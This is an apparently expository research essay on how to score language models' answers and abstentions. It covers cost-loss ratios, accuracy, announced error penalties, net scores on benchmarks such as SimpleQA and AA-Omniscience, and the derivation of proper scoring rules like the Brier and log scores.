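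Machine-learning researchers have found the same problem with AUROC, a common measure of discrimination. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that such scores can't be compared between models, because each model makes its own mistakes and so "induces its own binary classification problem". *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that a related measure of how well a classifier's confidence identifies its errors typically gives the highest scores at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most errors.

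*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) offers a reply to this criticism. It argues that real models are unlikely to behave like the one in an earlier experiment, whose AUROC rose as researchers made it artificially worse. Among 523 image classifiers, the one with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy, and the overall correlation between the two measures was 0.03. This is good evidence that AUROC isn't generally higher for inaccurate models. But a correlation so close to zero also means that a user can learn almost nothing from AUROC about how many mistakes a model makes, so it is a poor guide to which model to use. And spoiled answers would become more likely if developers trained models to do well on a measure that rewards such answers.

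*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) applies Ångström's cost model to classifiers and takes the frequency of the event as fixed. This assumption is reasonable for a cancer test, because a new test does not change how many patients have cancer. It fails when the event is a mistake by the model itself, because every new model changes how often mistakes occur. The rule for when to act still holds, since it concerns one answer at a time, but benchmarks based on the frequency of errors shift from one model to the next.

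### Comparing expense

The simplest remedy is to compare what users pay in total. Zellinger and Thomson do something close to this. They assign each use of an AI a price of error and a price of abstention in dollars, corresponding to L and C, and add the costs of running the model and waiting for it. They then choose the model with the lowest expected total.

They tested six models on hard mathematics questions. The three "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as the other three but made far fewer errors. If the cost of waiting is ignored, they were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.20, according to the paper's detailed results, or $0.01, according to its abstract. Both figures are so low that the reasoning models' accuracy outweighs their price for almost any user to whom errors matter. Relative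 economic value could not have shown this, because it leaves out most of the benefit of making fewer errors.

Expense is easier to interpret when we subtract it from the user's expense without the system. For weather, that baseline was the lower of the expenses of always protecting and never protecting. Someone with no AI answer has nothing to rely on, so she has to look everything up or go without and accept the consequences. Always protecting is therefore the natural baseline, and it is the same for every system. By this measure, the first system, with its calibrated confidences, saves the novelist 36.5 and the student 7.5, while the second saves them 50 and 10.

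Tammet and colleagues use as their baseline what a user with perfect foresight would spend, which is C for every faulty answer, and subtract it from each method's expense. They note that this doesn't affect their comparisons, because the amount is the same for every method they test. It is the same because they apply every method to the same answers. This baseline doesn't work when systems give different answers, because the system with more faults gets a larger sum subtracted from its expense. The table shows that this can reverse the order for the student.

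| | Novelist, first system | Novelist, second system | Student, first system | Student, second system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative economic value | 0.36 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Expense beyond perfect foresight | 7 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Total expense | 23.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Saving against always protecting | 36.5 | 50 | 7.5 | 10 |

Two recent papers already score language models by the saving compared with always protecting, though neither describes its scores in those terms. A user who relies on a correct answer saves C. If the answer is wrong, she saves C but loses L. If the system abstains, she looks the answer up, as she would have anyway, and saves nothing. In units of C, these outcomes are worth 1, −*t*/(1 − *t*) and 0, the payoffs Wu and colleagues use. In units of L, they are worth 1 − *t*, −*t* and 0, the payoffs in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* by Terven, Córdova-Esparza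 and colleagues (2026). Both papers' results can therefore show whether real systems save their users anything.

Terven and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on factual questions at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which correspond to users with cost-loss ratios of 0.35 and 0.15. They trained a separate "selector" to estimate the probability that each answer was correct, and the system showed an answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. Looking everything up would have cost these users 0.35 and 0.15 of L per question. On 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, the selector reduced those expenses by 0.077 of L (22%) at the lower threshold and 0.008 (5%) at the higher one.

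A comparison method used the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right, after calibration. At the 85% threshold, this method showed the user only two of the 2,000 answers. Both were correct, but she still had to look up the other 1,998. Calibration had made the system safe for her, but it saved her almost no lookups because the estimates didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

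The selector did worse on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions. Only 54% of the answers it showed were correct at the 65% threshold, and only 66% at the 85% threshold. Both users would have done better to look everything up. The researchers had calibrated the selector on TriviaQA and not adjusted it for the new questions. CAWCR warns of a similar problem with weather forecasts.

Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that users who take a model's confidence at face value can lose much more than this. Wu and colleagues averaged the payoffs over users with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, all twelve models had negative scores, so these users would on average have done better to ignore the models and look everything up. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o got 11.7% right and scored −5.06. Users who relied on its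 stated confidence had an average expense per question of about six times the cost of checking. An overconfident hedge can therefore be far worse than an abstention, although a calibrated hedge never is for an ideal user. Much of GPT-4o's loss comes from users with thresholds near 1, because an error at a threshold of 98% has a payoff of −49. GPT-4o is also an old model. GPT-oss, an open-weight model, got 75% of the same problems right and scored 0.57.

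An expense figure also depends on which questions people ask. When Terven and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B the threshold and let it decide whether to answer, 43% of the answers it gave on TriviaQA were wrong, compared with 74% on NQ-Open. Weather services have a similar problem, since a forecast that is valuable in the mountains may be worthless on the coast. But a weather service knows where its users live, while a general-purpose chatbot gets questions from everywhere. A fair comparison of two systems must use the same questions for both, and the result applies only to users who ask questions like those.

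Wrong answers can also be harder to recognize than bad weather. A council learns by morning whether its roads froze, but someone who relies on a wrong date or dose may never find out, so she can't easily learn from experience how far to trust the system's confidence. Even researchers with an answer key can misjudge whether an answer is wrong. Terven and colleagues used an automatic check that counted an answer as correct only if it matched a listed one, ignoring small differences in form. One person later reviewed a sample of the answers with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 of the 62 marked wrong were right. The sample was not random, so the share among all answers marked wrong may be quite different. But the corrections raised the selector's average result on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004, which is no longer clearly worse than looking everything up.

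## One price for everyone: accuracy and stated error penalties

Calculating a user's expense requires her cost-loss ratio, which people who design AI tests rarely know. Most of them report accuracy, which seems not to require the ratio. Others deduct a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. Both methods give an error the same weight for every user, and we can work out which user that weight would suit.

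### The case for accuracy

Measuring accuracy doesn't require anyone to choose a penalty for errors, so nobody can pick one that makes their own model look better. Two laboratories can agree that a model got 72 dates out of 100 right even if they disagree about how much harm a wrong date does. Scores on the same questions can also be compared from one year to the next.

Accuracy also suits some users very well. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug in a project that has good automatic tests. If the model declines or its fix fails the tests, she has to write the fix herself, so an error is worse for her than an abstention only by the time spent running the tests. If the tests take two minutes and writing the fix takes three hours, she should want the model to try whenever its chance of success is above 2/180, or about 1%.

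A user whose loss from a wrong answer is almost equal to her cost of getting the answer elsewhere has a cost-loss ratio close to 1 and a confidence threshold close to 0. Accuracy gives no points for an abstention or a wrong answer, so it is the right score for a user whose threshold is exactly 0, for whom the two are equally bad.

Accuracy rewards some guesses that users would rather not have if checking an answer costs them less than being wrong. A guess with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average, and an abstention earns none, so guessing scores better on average however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any test with only two grades in which an abstention always gets the lower one. They argue that some possible reply must be correct, so whatever the model believes, at least one reply has a chance of getting the higher grade, while an abstention has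 none. A designer who chooses accuracy to avoid assumptions about stakes is therefore still making an extreme one, that checking an answer costs as much as being wrong.

The 100-question example from the previous section shows how badly this can mislead. The student in the table has a cost-loss ratio of 0.2.

| Policy | Accuracy | Student's expense |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 72.5% | 20 |
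| Abstain below 50% confidence | 68.5% | 15.5 |
| Abstain below 90% confidence | 47.5% | 12.5 |

Accuracy puts the three policies in exactly the wrong order for him.

### Accuracy in yes/no classification

"Accuracy" also commonly means the share of yes/no predictions that are right, which implies a different user. When a forecaster predicts ice or no ice each night, this score counts false alarms and misses equally. A false alarm costs the council C, because it grits roads that would have been fine. After a miss, the council loses L when it could have spent C on gritting, so the mistake costs it L − C. The two mistakes cost the same when C is half of L. The accuracy of a yes/no classifier is therefore the right score for a user with a cost-loss ratio of one half.

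To apply this second kind of accuracy to a language model, we would treat an abstention as a prediction that the answer would have been wrong, and count it as correct if it was. In the example, answering everything would still score 72.5%. Abstaining below 50% would score 84.5%, because 16 of the 20 withheld answers would have been wrong. Abstaining below 90% would score 72.5% again. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 would rank the policies the same way, with expenses of 27.5, 21.5 and 27.5.

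Hardly any question-answering benchmark works like this, partly because the grader would need to know what the model would have said. The usual score for a language model therefore gives no credit for well-placed caution, though readers who know accuracy from medical tests or spam filters may assume it gives some.

### Chow's rule and the open rubric

In 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a character-recognition machine should refuse to classify a character. In Chow's model, an error costs 1, a rejection costs *c* and a correct reading costs nothing. The machine should reject a character when its most likely reading has a probability below 1 − *c*. This is the cost-loss rule with expense measured in units of L, so *c* is the cost-loss ratio. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the scores now proposed for language models are Chow's loss with a rejection cost of 1 − *t*.

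The best-known of these proposals is the *open rubric* of Kalai and colleagues, which adds the scoring rule to the question itself. The model reads, for example, that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, so it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. In general, the three scores are 1, *t* and 0. They are exactly 1 minus the user's expense in units of L, for a user with C/L = 1 − *t*:

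| Reply | User's expense | 1 − expense/L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Abstention | C | 1 − C/L | *t* |
| Wrong answer | L | 0 | 0 |

We can check this with the student, whose threshold is 80%. When the system abstains below 90%, it gets 47.5 answers right and abstains 50 times, so it scores 47.5 + 50 × 0.8 = 87.5. The expense in the earlier table was 12.5, which is 100 − 87.5.

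The score assumes that the user relies on every answer and looks up whatever the system withholds. Someone who knew how often the system was wrong might do better to ignore it. Answering everything scores 72.5 at the student's threshold, but a system that always abstained would score 80, because he would look everything up at an expense of 20. A system beats constant abstention only if the fraction of its answers that are correct exceeds *t*. This comparison needs only the numbers of right and wrong answers, so we can make it for almost any published result.

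Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing the result by 1 − *t* gives the payoffs Wu and colleagues use. With these payoffs, an abstention scores 0, and a negative total means the user would have done better without the system. A wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), which is called the *error penalty*, λ.

| Threshold *t* | Error penalty λ | Cost-loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
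| 0.75 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which contains an earlier version of the proposal, mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75. The paper's own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model should answer whenever it is more than 67% sure.

### Why announce the penalty

Penalties for wrong answers are much older than language models. The preprint lists several large exams that use them or once did, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Students can read the penalty in the instructions and decide when to guess. Researchers who penalized language models for errors mostly did so without telling the model.

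Announcing the penalty matters because no single abstention policy suits every user, as the example with 100 questions showed. If the test doesn't specify which user it represents, a model has to assume one, and no imperfect model can be best for all of them. Once the threshold is in the question, the same model can serve each user, provided it can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

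Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect likely harm, but they think it is impractical to find because it depends on the problem, the application and the users. They say developers would be unlikely to agree on a hidden penalty, and students marked with one would call it unfair. An announced penalty, they argue, is fair to every model even if someone picks it at random.

I find this convincing as an argument about fairness, but it doesn't provide what forecasters wanted from a score. A random threshold is a good test of whether a model can follow instructions about risk, but the resulting score describes a real user's expense only if that user has the same threshold.

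### How common is the incentive to guess?

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, taken from four leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for an abstention, though a judge might conceivably accept "I don't know" on one of them, IFEval. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. It may score a wrong answer above an abstention, because "I don't know" doesn't help the user and would probably get 3 or 4 points, while a reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6.

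This does equal harm only if wrong answers are equally hard to spot. SWE-bench, one of the nine, runs tests on a model's software repairs, so its score suits the programmer described earlier. IFEval measures whether text obeys instructions such as "do not use any commas", which a user can often check for herself. The incentive to guess seems much more harmful in GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which consist largely of hard academic questions, because people who ask such questions usually can't recognize a wrong answer.

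Accuracy can favor a model that gives many more wrong answers. On the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model. The next table gives the scores at four thresholds, calculated from these percentages.

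| Threshold | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.4 (novelist) | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 (student) | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.98 (clinician) | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Only users with thresholds below about 8% should prefer o4-mini. GPT-5-mini was right in only 43% of its answers, so a user with a threshold above 43% would do better with no model. GPT-5-mini is barely useful to the novelist, and the student and the clinician should ignore both models on questions like these.

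When the researchers told both models that only correct answers counted, so they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%. It attempted about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right. If we treat the extra attempts as answers it had been withholding, only about 9% of those answers were right. GPT-5-mini's abstentions had therefore served nearly everyone, even though they lowered its accuracy score.

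Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring by accuracy also helps explain why models still make things up, because developers choose data, designs and training methods that raise their scores. The incentive exists, but the survey and the comparison don't show how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on SimpleQA, so developers can evidently resist the incentive at least sometimes.

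### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see which scores would encourage a developer to adopt a safeguard against made-up answers. The safeguard was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained.

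The researchers ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without the check. They asked the questions as written, then with an open rubric at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | No rubric, penalty 0 | No rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
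|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy. The check lowers every model's accuracy because it sometimes withholds an answer that would have been right, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. With an open rubric, the check raises every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9, which gives developers a reason to include it.

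Two different changes produce this reversal. With a penalty of 1, deducting points for errors is enough, since the second column shows that the check helps all four models even when they know nothing about the penalty. With a penalty of 0, the researchers had to change the check. The rubric told the models never to abstain, so the system chose the better of two inconsistent answers instead of withholding them. The gains in the third column are only 0.01 or 0.02, and they come from a second attempt rather than from caution. They show that a cautious system doesn't lose accuracy under an open rubric, because it knows when not to be cautious, but they don't show that abstaining raises accuracy scores.

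Announcing the penalty raised scores even without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the threshold increased, though later tests are less encouraging about whether models obey a stated threshold.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, even though they were given the rubric. They would have scored higher by always abstaining. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.25 or 0.1 would have done better to look everything up than to rely on the answers. The models answered questions on which they should have abstained, but a penalty of 1 would not have revealed this because all four scores were positive.

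### Net scores and AA-Omniscience

The most common penalty on current leaderboards is 1, so a wrong answer cancels a right one. Anthropic used such a "net score" in its safety and performance report on Claude Opus 4.6. The quiz show *Jeopardy!* has the same odds: a contestant who buzzes in wins the value of the clue if she is right and loses it if she is wrong. Under these "Jeopardy odds", a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold better than accuracy's threshold of zero but not right for every use.

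AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has made this score prominent. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for leading models. Models answer from memory, without searching. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention or a partly correct answer scores 0. The average score, multiplied by 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

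The rubric's instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident and say that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better. A model that therefore answered only when it was 90% sure would lose points by being more careful than the score requires. The penalty of 1 for a wrong answer also has little to do with users, since Jackson and colleagues chose it to match the reward for a correct answer.

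In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had higher accuracy. A model that always abstained would have come fourth. I think this result is correct, though Jackson and colleagues call it a limitation of the score. Most of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so a user with a cost-loss ratio of one half would have done better to look everything up.

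Models have since improved enormously. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% at its highest setting. These two numbers tell us more than either does alone. They imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong and that it abstained or was partly right on the other 9%. We can then estimate the score at other penalties:

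| Penalty | Threshold | Claude Fable 5.2's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 43 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −29 |

About 87% of its definite answers were correct, compared with about 54% for Claude 4.1 Opus on the first version. The student, with a threshold of 80%, can now save money by relying on the best model even for hard questions, but the clinician, with a threshold of 98%, still can't. The model might have scored better in the last row if it had been told the penalty, because it could have abstained more often.

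Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. The figures above imply a rate of roughly 57% for Claude Fable 5.2, so when it doesn't know something, it still gives a wrong answer more often than not. Hallucination rate has the opposite fault to accuracy, because abstaining can lower it but never raise it, and a model that never answered would have a perfect rate of zero. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

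Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines the two faulty measures instead of using the net score. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the company's overall index of model intelligence, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. This weighting has a strange consequence for the strongest models.

If a system answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on 9, it gets 7.9 index points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate of 12/21, for a total of 10.04. If it had correctly answered one of the questions it abstained on, it would get 8 points for accuracy, but its hallucination rate would rise to 12/20, which gets only 2 points. The total would fall to 10.00, even though the system made no new mistakes and one more user got a correct answer. The net score would rise from 67 to 68.

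The implied penalty for an error also varies between models. With these weights, a system that abstains on every question gains by answering once its confidence exceeds 33%, while the system in the example wouldn't gain by answering another question even if it were certain. A user's stakes don't depend on how many other questions the system got right. A stated penalty may suit only some users, but those users at least have similar stakes.

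### What a single price leaves out

A test with one penalty shows only whether a model's confidence was above or below the threshold. With a penalty of 1, a model that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer, and they get the same score if they are right. The difference hardly matters to a user with a threshold of 50%, who would rely on either answer, but it matters a lot to the student and the clinician.

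In the example with 100 questions, a system that abstains when its answer is less than 50% likely to be right gets a net score of 57. It gets the same score whether or not it tells users which answers are 95% likely to be right and which only 70%, although the student would save money by looking up the doubtful ones.

Graders may treat a hedged answer the same as an unhedged one. In AA-Omniscience, the grading model marks a reply as "not attempted" only when it contains no answer, so a wrong date given with 30% confidence would probably lose as many points as the same date stated as fact. Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories of reply (correct, incorrect and abstaining) as deliberately simple, and would like tests that can handle phrases such as "I would guess".

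Kalai and colleagues also give a reason to prefer abstentions to hedges in some cases. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration as well as accuracy, and a model could get a perfect calibration score by giving only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues would rather the model withheld those answers, since some people ignore warnings. For users who heed the warning, the wrong answers are no worse than abstentions. Whether abstentions are better therefore depends on how people behave, which a scoring rule can't determine.

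Testing at several penalties provides some of the information that a single penalty leaves out. If a model answers a question at a threshold of 75% but abstains at 90%, its confidence is presumably between the two. Kalai and colleagues call a model *behaviorally calibrated* if it answers at each threshold exactly when its chance of being right is above that threshold. A tester can check this by comparing the share of correct answers at different thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence. This also avoids awkward replies such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". But testing four thresholds requires asking every question four times, and if the highest is 90%, the results won't show whether the model can meet the clinician's threshold of 98%.

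A more basic difficulty, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. The open rubric tests what a model does when the stakes are stated. In ordinary use, either the developer picks a default, which again applies the same error penalty to everyone, or the model has to infer the stakes from context. There may be no context to use, because the novelist and the clinician may type the same question. Setting a different penalty for each question doesn't help either, since these two users need different penalties for the same one.

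So a model that does well at every stated threshold could serve any user whose threshold it is given. This is much more useful in an application built for one purpose, such as a hospital's drug reference, where the developer can put a threshold in the instructions, than in a general chatbot.

### How much data a threshold takes to learn

A model that faces an error penalty has to learn both what to answer and when to abstain from its training data. Jiang asks how many examples this takes and how much abstaining can reduce that number.

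The setting is simpler than that of a real language model. Every question has two possible answers, such as yes and no. The correct answers follow some rule from a known family, and the training examples contain no errors. After seeing *n* examples, the learner faces new questions, and Jiang measures how far its average score falls short of a perfect 1. An abstention falls short by 1 and an error by 1/(1 − *t*). This shortfall is the user's average expense in units of C, because an abstention costs her C and an error costs her L = C/(1 − *t*). The theorem concerns the smallest worst-case shortfall that any learner can achieve.

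The option to abstain doesn't change that guarantee when the threshold is 50% or lower. A coin toss between two possible answers is right half the time, so its average loss is L/2, which is no worse than abstaining if L is at most 2C.

When the threshold *t* is above 50%, abstaining can reduce the shortfall by a factor of at most 1/[2(1 − *t*)], which is 2 at 75% and 5 at 90%. Jiang finds that how much of this reduction a learner gets varies widely between families of rules.

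The full reduction occurs when facts are isolated, meaning that each question has its own answer, unrelated to the others. The answers a learner has seen then give it no information about the rest, so it should answer the questions it has seen and abstain on the others. Its shortfall is the chance that a new question concerns a fact it never saw. This chance doesn't depend on the threshold, so a stricter threshold requires no more data.

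Abstaining helps little when exceptions are rare. Suppose at most five of a company's 10,000 products contain a banned ingredient, and a learner must say whether a given product does. "No" is nearly always right, but any product the learner hasn't seen could be one of the five. It can abstain on all unseen products, which is wasteful, or say "no" and occasionally make a heavily penalized error. With enough examples, abstaining improves the guarantee by less than a factor of 2, however high the penalty, as long as the exceptions remain rare enough.

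Many rules with boundaries in several dimensions behave similarly, such as a rule that a treatment is suitable only within certain ranges of age and weight. Once there is plenty of data, the number of examples needed for a given shortfall grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − *t*), so it is about ten times as large at 99% as at 90%. Rules that depend on one unknown feature out of many fall between these cases, and abstaining helps with them by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of 1/(1 − *t*).

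The VC dimension is a standard measure of the rule's difficulty without abstentions. It is the largest number of questions for which the family allows every combination of answers. At thresholds up to 50%, it determines the guarantee to within a constant factor. Above 50%, two families with the same VC dimension can need very different amounts of data, so a developer can't assume that a model trained successfully at a penalty of 1 needs only a little more data for a penalty of 9.

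The encouraging result for isolated facts is the most relevant to benchmarks such as SimpleQA, but it assumes that the learner has a record of which facts it has seen, and a language model keeps no such record. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has so far been trained only to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen exactly once is also a standard estimate of how often a new question will concern an unseen fact, so Jiang's ideal learner would abstain about as often as such a model makes things up.

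The 50% limit comes from having only two possible answers. With *m* equally likely answers, a blind guess is right with probability 1/*m*, so by the same reasoning abstaining on an unknown fact should start to help at a threshold of 1/*m*, or about 0.3% for a birthday.

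## Proper scoring rules and the users hidden inside them

An error penalty suits users with one particular threshold, while a calibrated confidence lets each user apply her own. A test can therefore score the probability a system reports instead of its decision to answer. The system then needs no instructions about stakes, provided that it can't gain by misreporting. A *proper scoring rule* ensures this by giving a system its best expected score when it reports its actual probability estimate. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score.

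### The Brier and log scores

The two best-known strictly proper rules are both penalties, so lower is better.

| | Answer correct (*Z* = 1) | Answer wrong (*Z* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − *q*)² | *q*² |
| Log score | −ln *q* | −ln(1 − *q*) |

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between *q* and *Z*. An answer stated with 80% confidence gets a penalty of 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The log score's penalties for the same answer are 0.22 and 1.61.

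To prove that the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose that an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the system reports *q*. The expected penalty is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The report *q* affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. The same algebra applies if *p* is the probability the system believes, so reporting that belief minimizes the penalty expected under it. The linear score in the first section rewarded a forecaster for reporting a 70% chance of rain as 100%. Under the Brier score, the same lie raises her expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

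The expected log penalty changes with the report *q* at a rate of (*q* − *p*)/[*q*(1 − *q*)]. This rate is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so the minimum is again at *q* = *p*. The main practical difference is that the log penalty has no upper limit. If a system gives one wrong answer with 100% confidence, its average penalty is infinite, however many good answers it gives.

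Despite these advantages, machine-learning researchers seldom report the Brier or log score for yes/no classifiers. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and both scores were rare at all three.

### Averaging over users

We can derive both formulas from the cost-loss model by adding up what different users lose, although neither formula has a term for a user, a cost or a threshold.

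A user with threshold *t* relies on an answer if *q* is at least *t* and otherwise checks it. Checking costs her 1 − *t* in units of L. If she had known whether the answer was correct, she would have relied on a correct one at no cost and checked a wrong one at a cost of 1 − *t*. Her *regret* is her actual cost minus what her cost would have been with that knowledge.

| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
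|---|---|---|
| She relies on it | 0 | *t* |
| She checks it | 1 − *t* | 0 |

The top right entry is *t* because she loses 1 but would have paid 1 − *t* in any case.

Now imagine a crowd of users with the same L and with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the answer is correct, those with thresholds above *q* have checked it needlessly. If it is wrong, those with thresholds up to *q* have relied on it. The average regret is:

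∫ (1 − *t*) d*t* from *q* to 1 = ½(1 − *q*)², if the answer is correct

∫ *t* d*t* from 0 to *q* = ½*q*², if the answer is wrong

The average regret is half the Brier score, whether the answer is right or wrong. When a system states 80% confidence and its answer is right, the fifth of users with the highest thresholds check it unnecessarily, and the average regret is 0.02. When the answer is wrong, the other four fifths rely on it, and the average regret is 0.32.

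To get the log score, we weight each user's regret by 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)] before adding up the regrets. The first integral becomes that of 1/*t* from *q* to 1, which is −ln *q*, and the second becomes that of 1/(1 − *t*) from 0 to *q*, which is −ln(1 − *q*). The weights grow without limit as *t* approaches 0 or 1, so users with extreme stakes dominate the log score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes the economist Reinhard Selten's objection that the log score treats giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin".

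Any other non-negative weights also produce a proper score. If a system reports the true probability, every user makes the choice with the lower expected expense for her. No other report can reduce anyone's expected regret, so none can reduce the weighted average. If all the weight is on one threshold, the score is still proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of that threshold the report falls.

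The converse is also true, and more surprising: every proper score, apart from some technical exceptions, is an average of this kind. Suppose a score imposes a penalty *f*(*q*) on a correct answer and *g*(*q*) on a wrong one, and both are smooth. If honesty is optimal, a tiny change in the report away from *q* = *p* makes no difference to the expected penalty, so

*p f*′(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*g*′(*p*) = 0

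for every *p*. It follows that −*f*′(*p*)/(1 − *p*) and *g*′(*p*)/*p* are equal. Call their common value *w*(*p*). The expected penalty then changes with the report at a rate of *w*(*q*)(*q* − *p*), and honesty can be optimal for every *p* only if *w* is never negative. Integrating the two slopes gives *f*(*q*) as the integral of (1 − *t*)*w*(*t*) over thresholds above *q*, and *g*(*q*) as the integral of *t w*(*t*) over thresholds below *q*, apart from constants. These are the regrets in the table, weighted by *w*(*t*).

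Flores and colleagues credit Shuford, Albert and Massengill with first describing proper scores by such an integral in 1966, Leonard Savage with interpreting its variable as a rate of substitution in 1971, and Mark Schervish with recognizing in 1989 that the integral runs over yes/no decisions with different costs. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) calls the integral representation essentially a consequence of Taylor's theorem. David Hand later reached it independently, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts, and used it to show that AUROC also averages over users when a classifier is calibrated. In that case, the classifier's own scores determine which users count.

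Savage also gave a geometric version, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends as perhaps the best way to think about proper scores. For the Brier score, an honest system's expected penalty plotted against *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), an arch that is highest at 50%. If a system always reports *q*, its expected penalty follows the straight line tangent to the arch at *q*. This line equals *q*² at *p* = 0 and (1 − *q*)² at *p* = 1, which are the two possible Brier penalties for reporting *q*. The line never passes below the arch, so misreporting never lowers the expected penalty. A score gives more weight to users with threshold *t* if its curve bends more sharply at *t*. The Brier arch bends equally everywhere, so the Brier score weights all thresholds equally.

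Flores and colleagues omit the factor of one half from the identity, as if the Brier score equalled the average regret. A correct answer stated at 0% confidence shows why the factor is needed. Every user looks it up, at an average cost of 0.5, but the Brier score is 1. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, include the half, while Dimitriadis and colleagues double each user's regret so that they don't need it. The omission doesn't change how systems rank, but anyone who used the printed formula to convert a Brier score into an expense would get twice the right amount.

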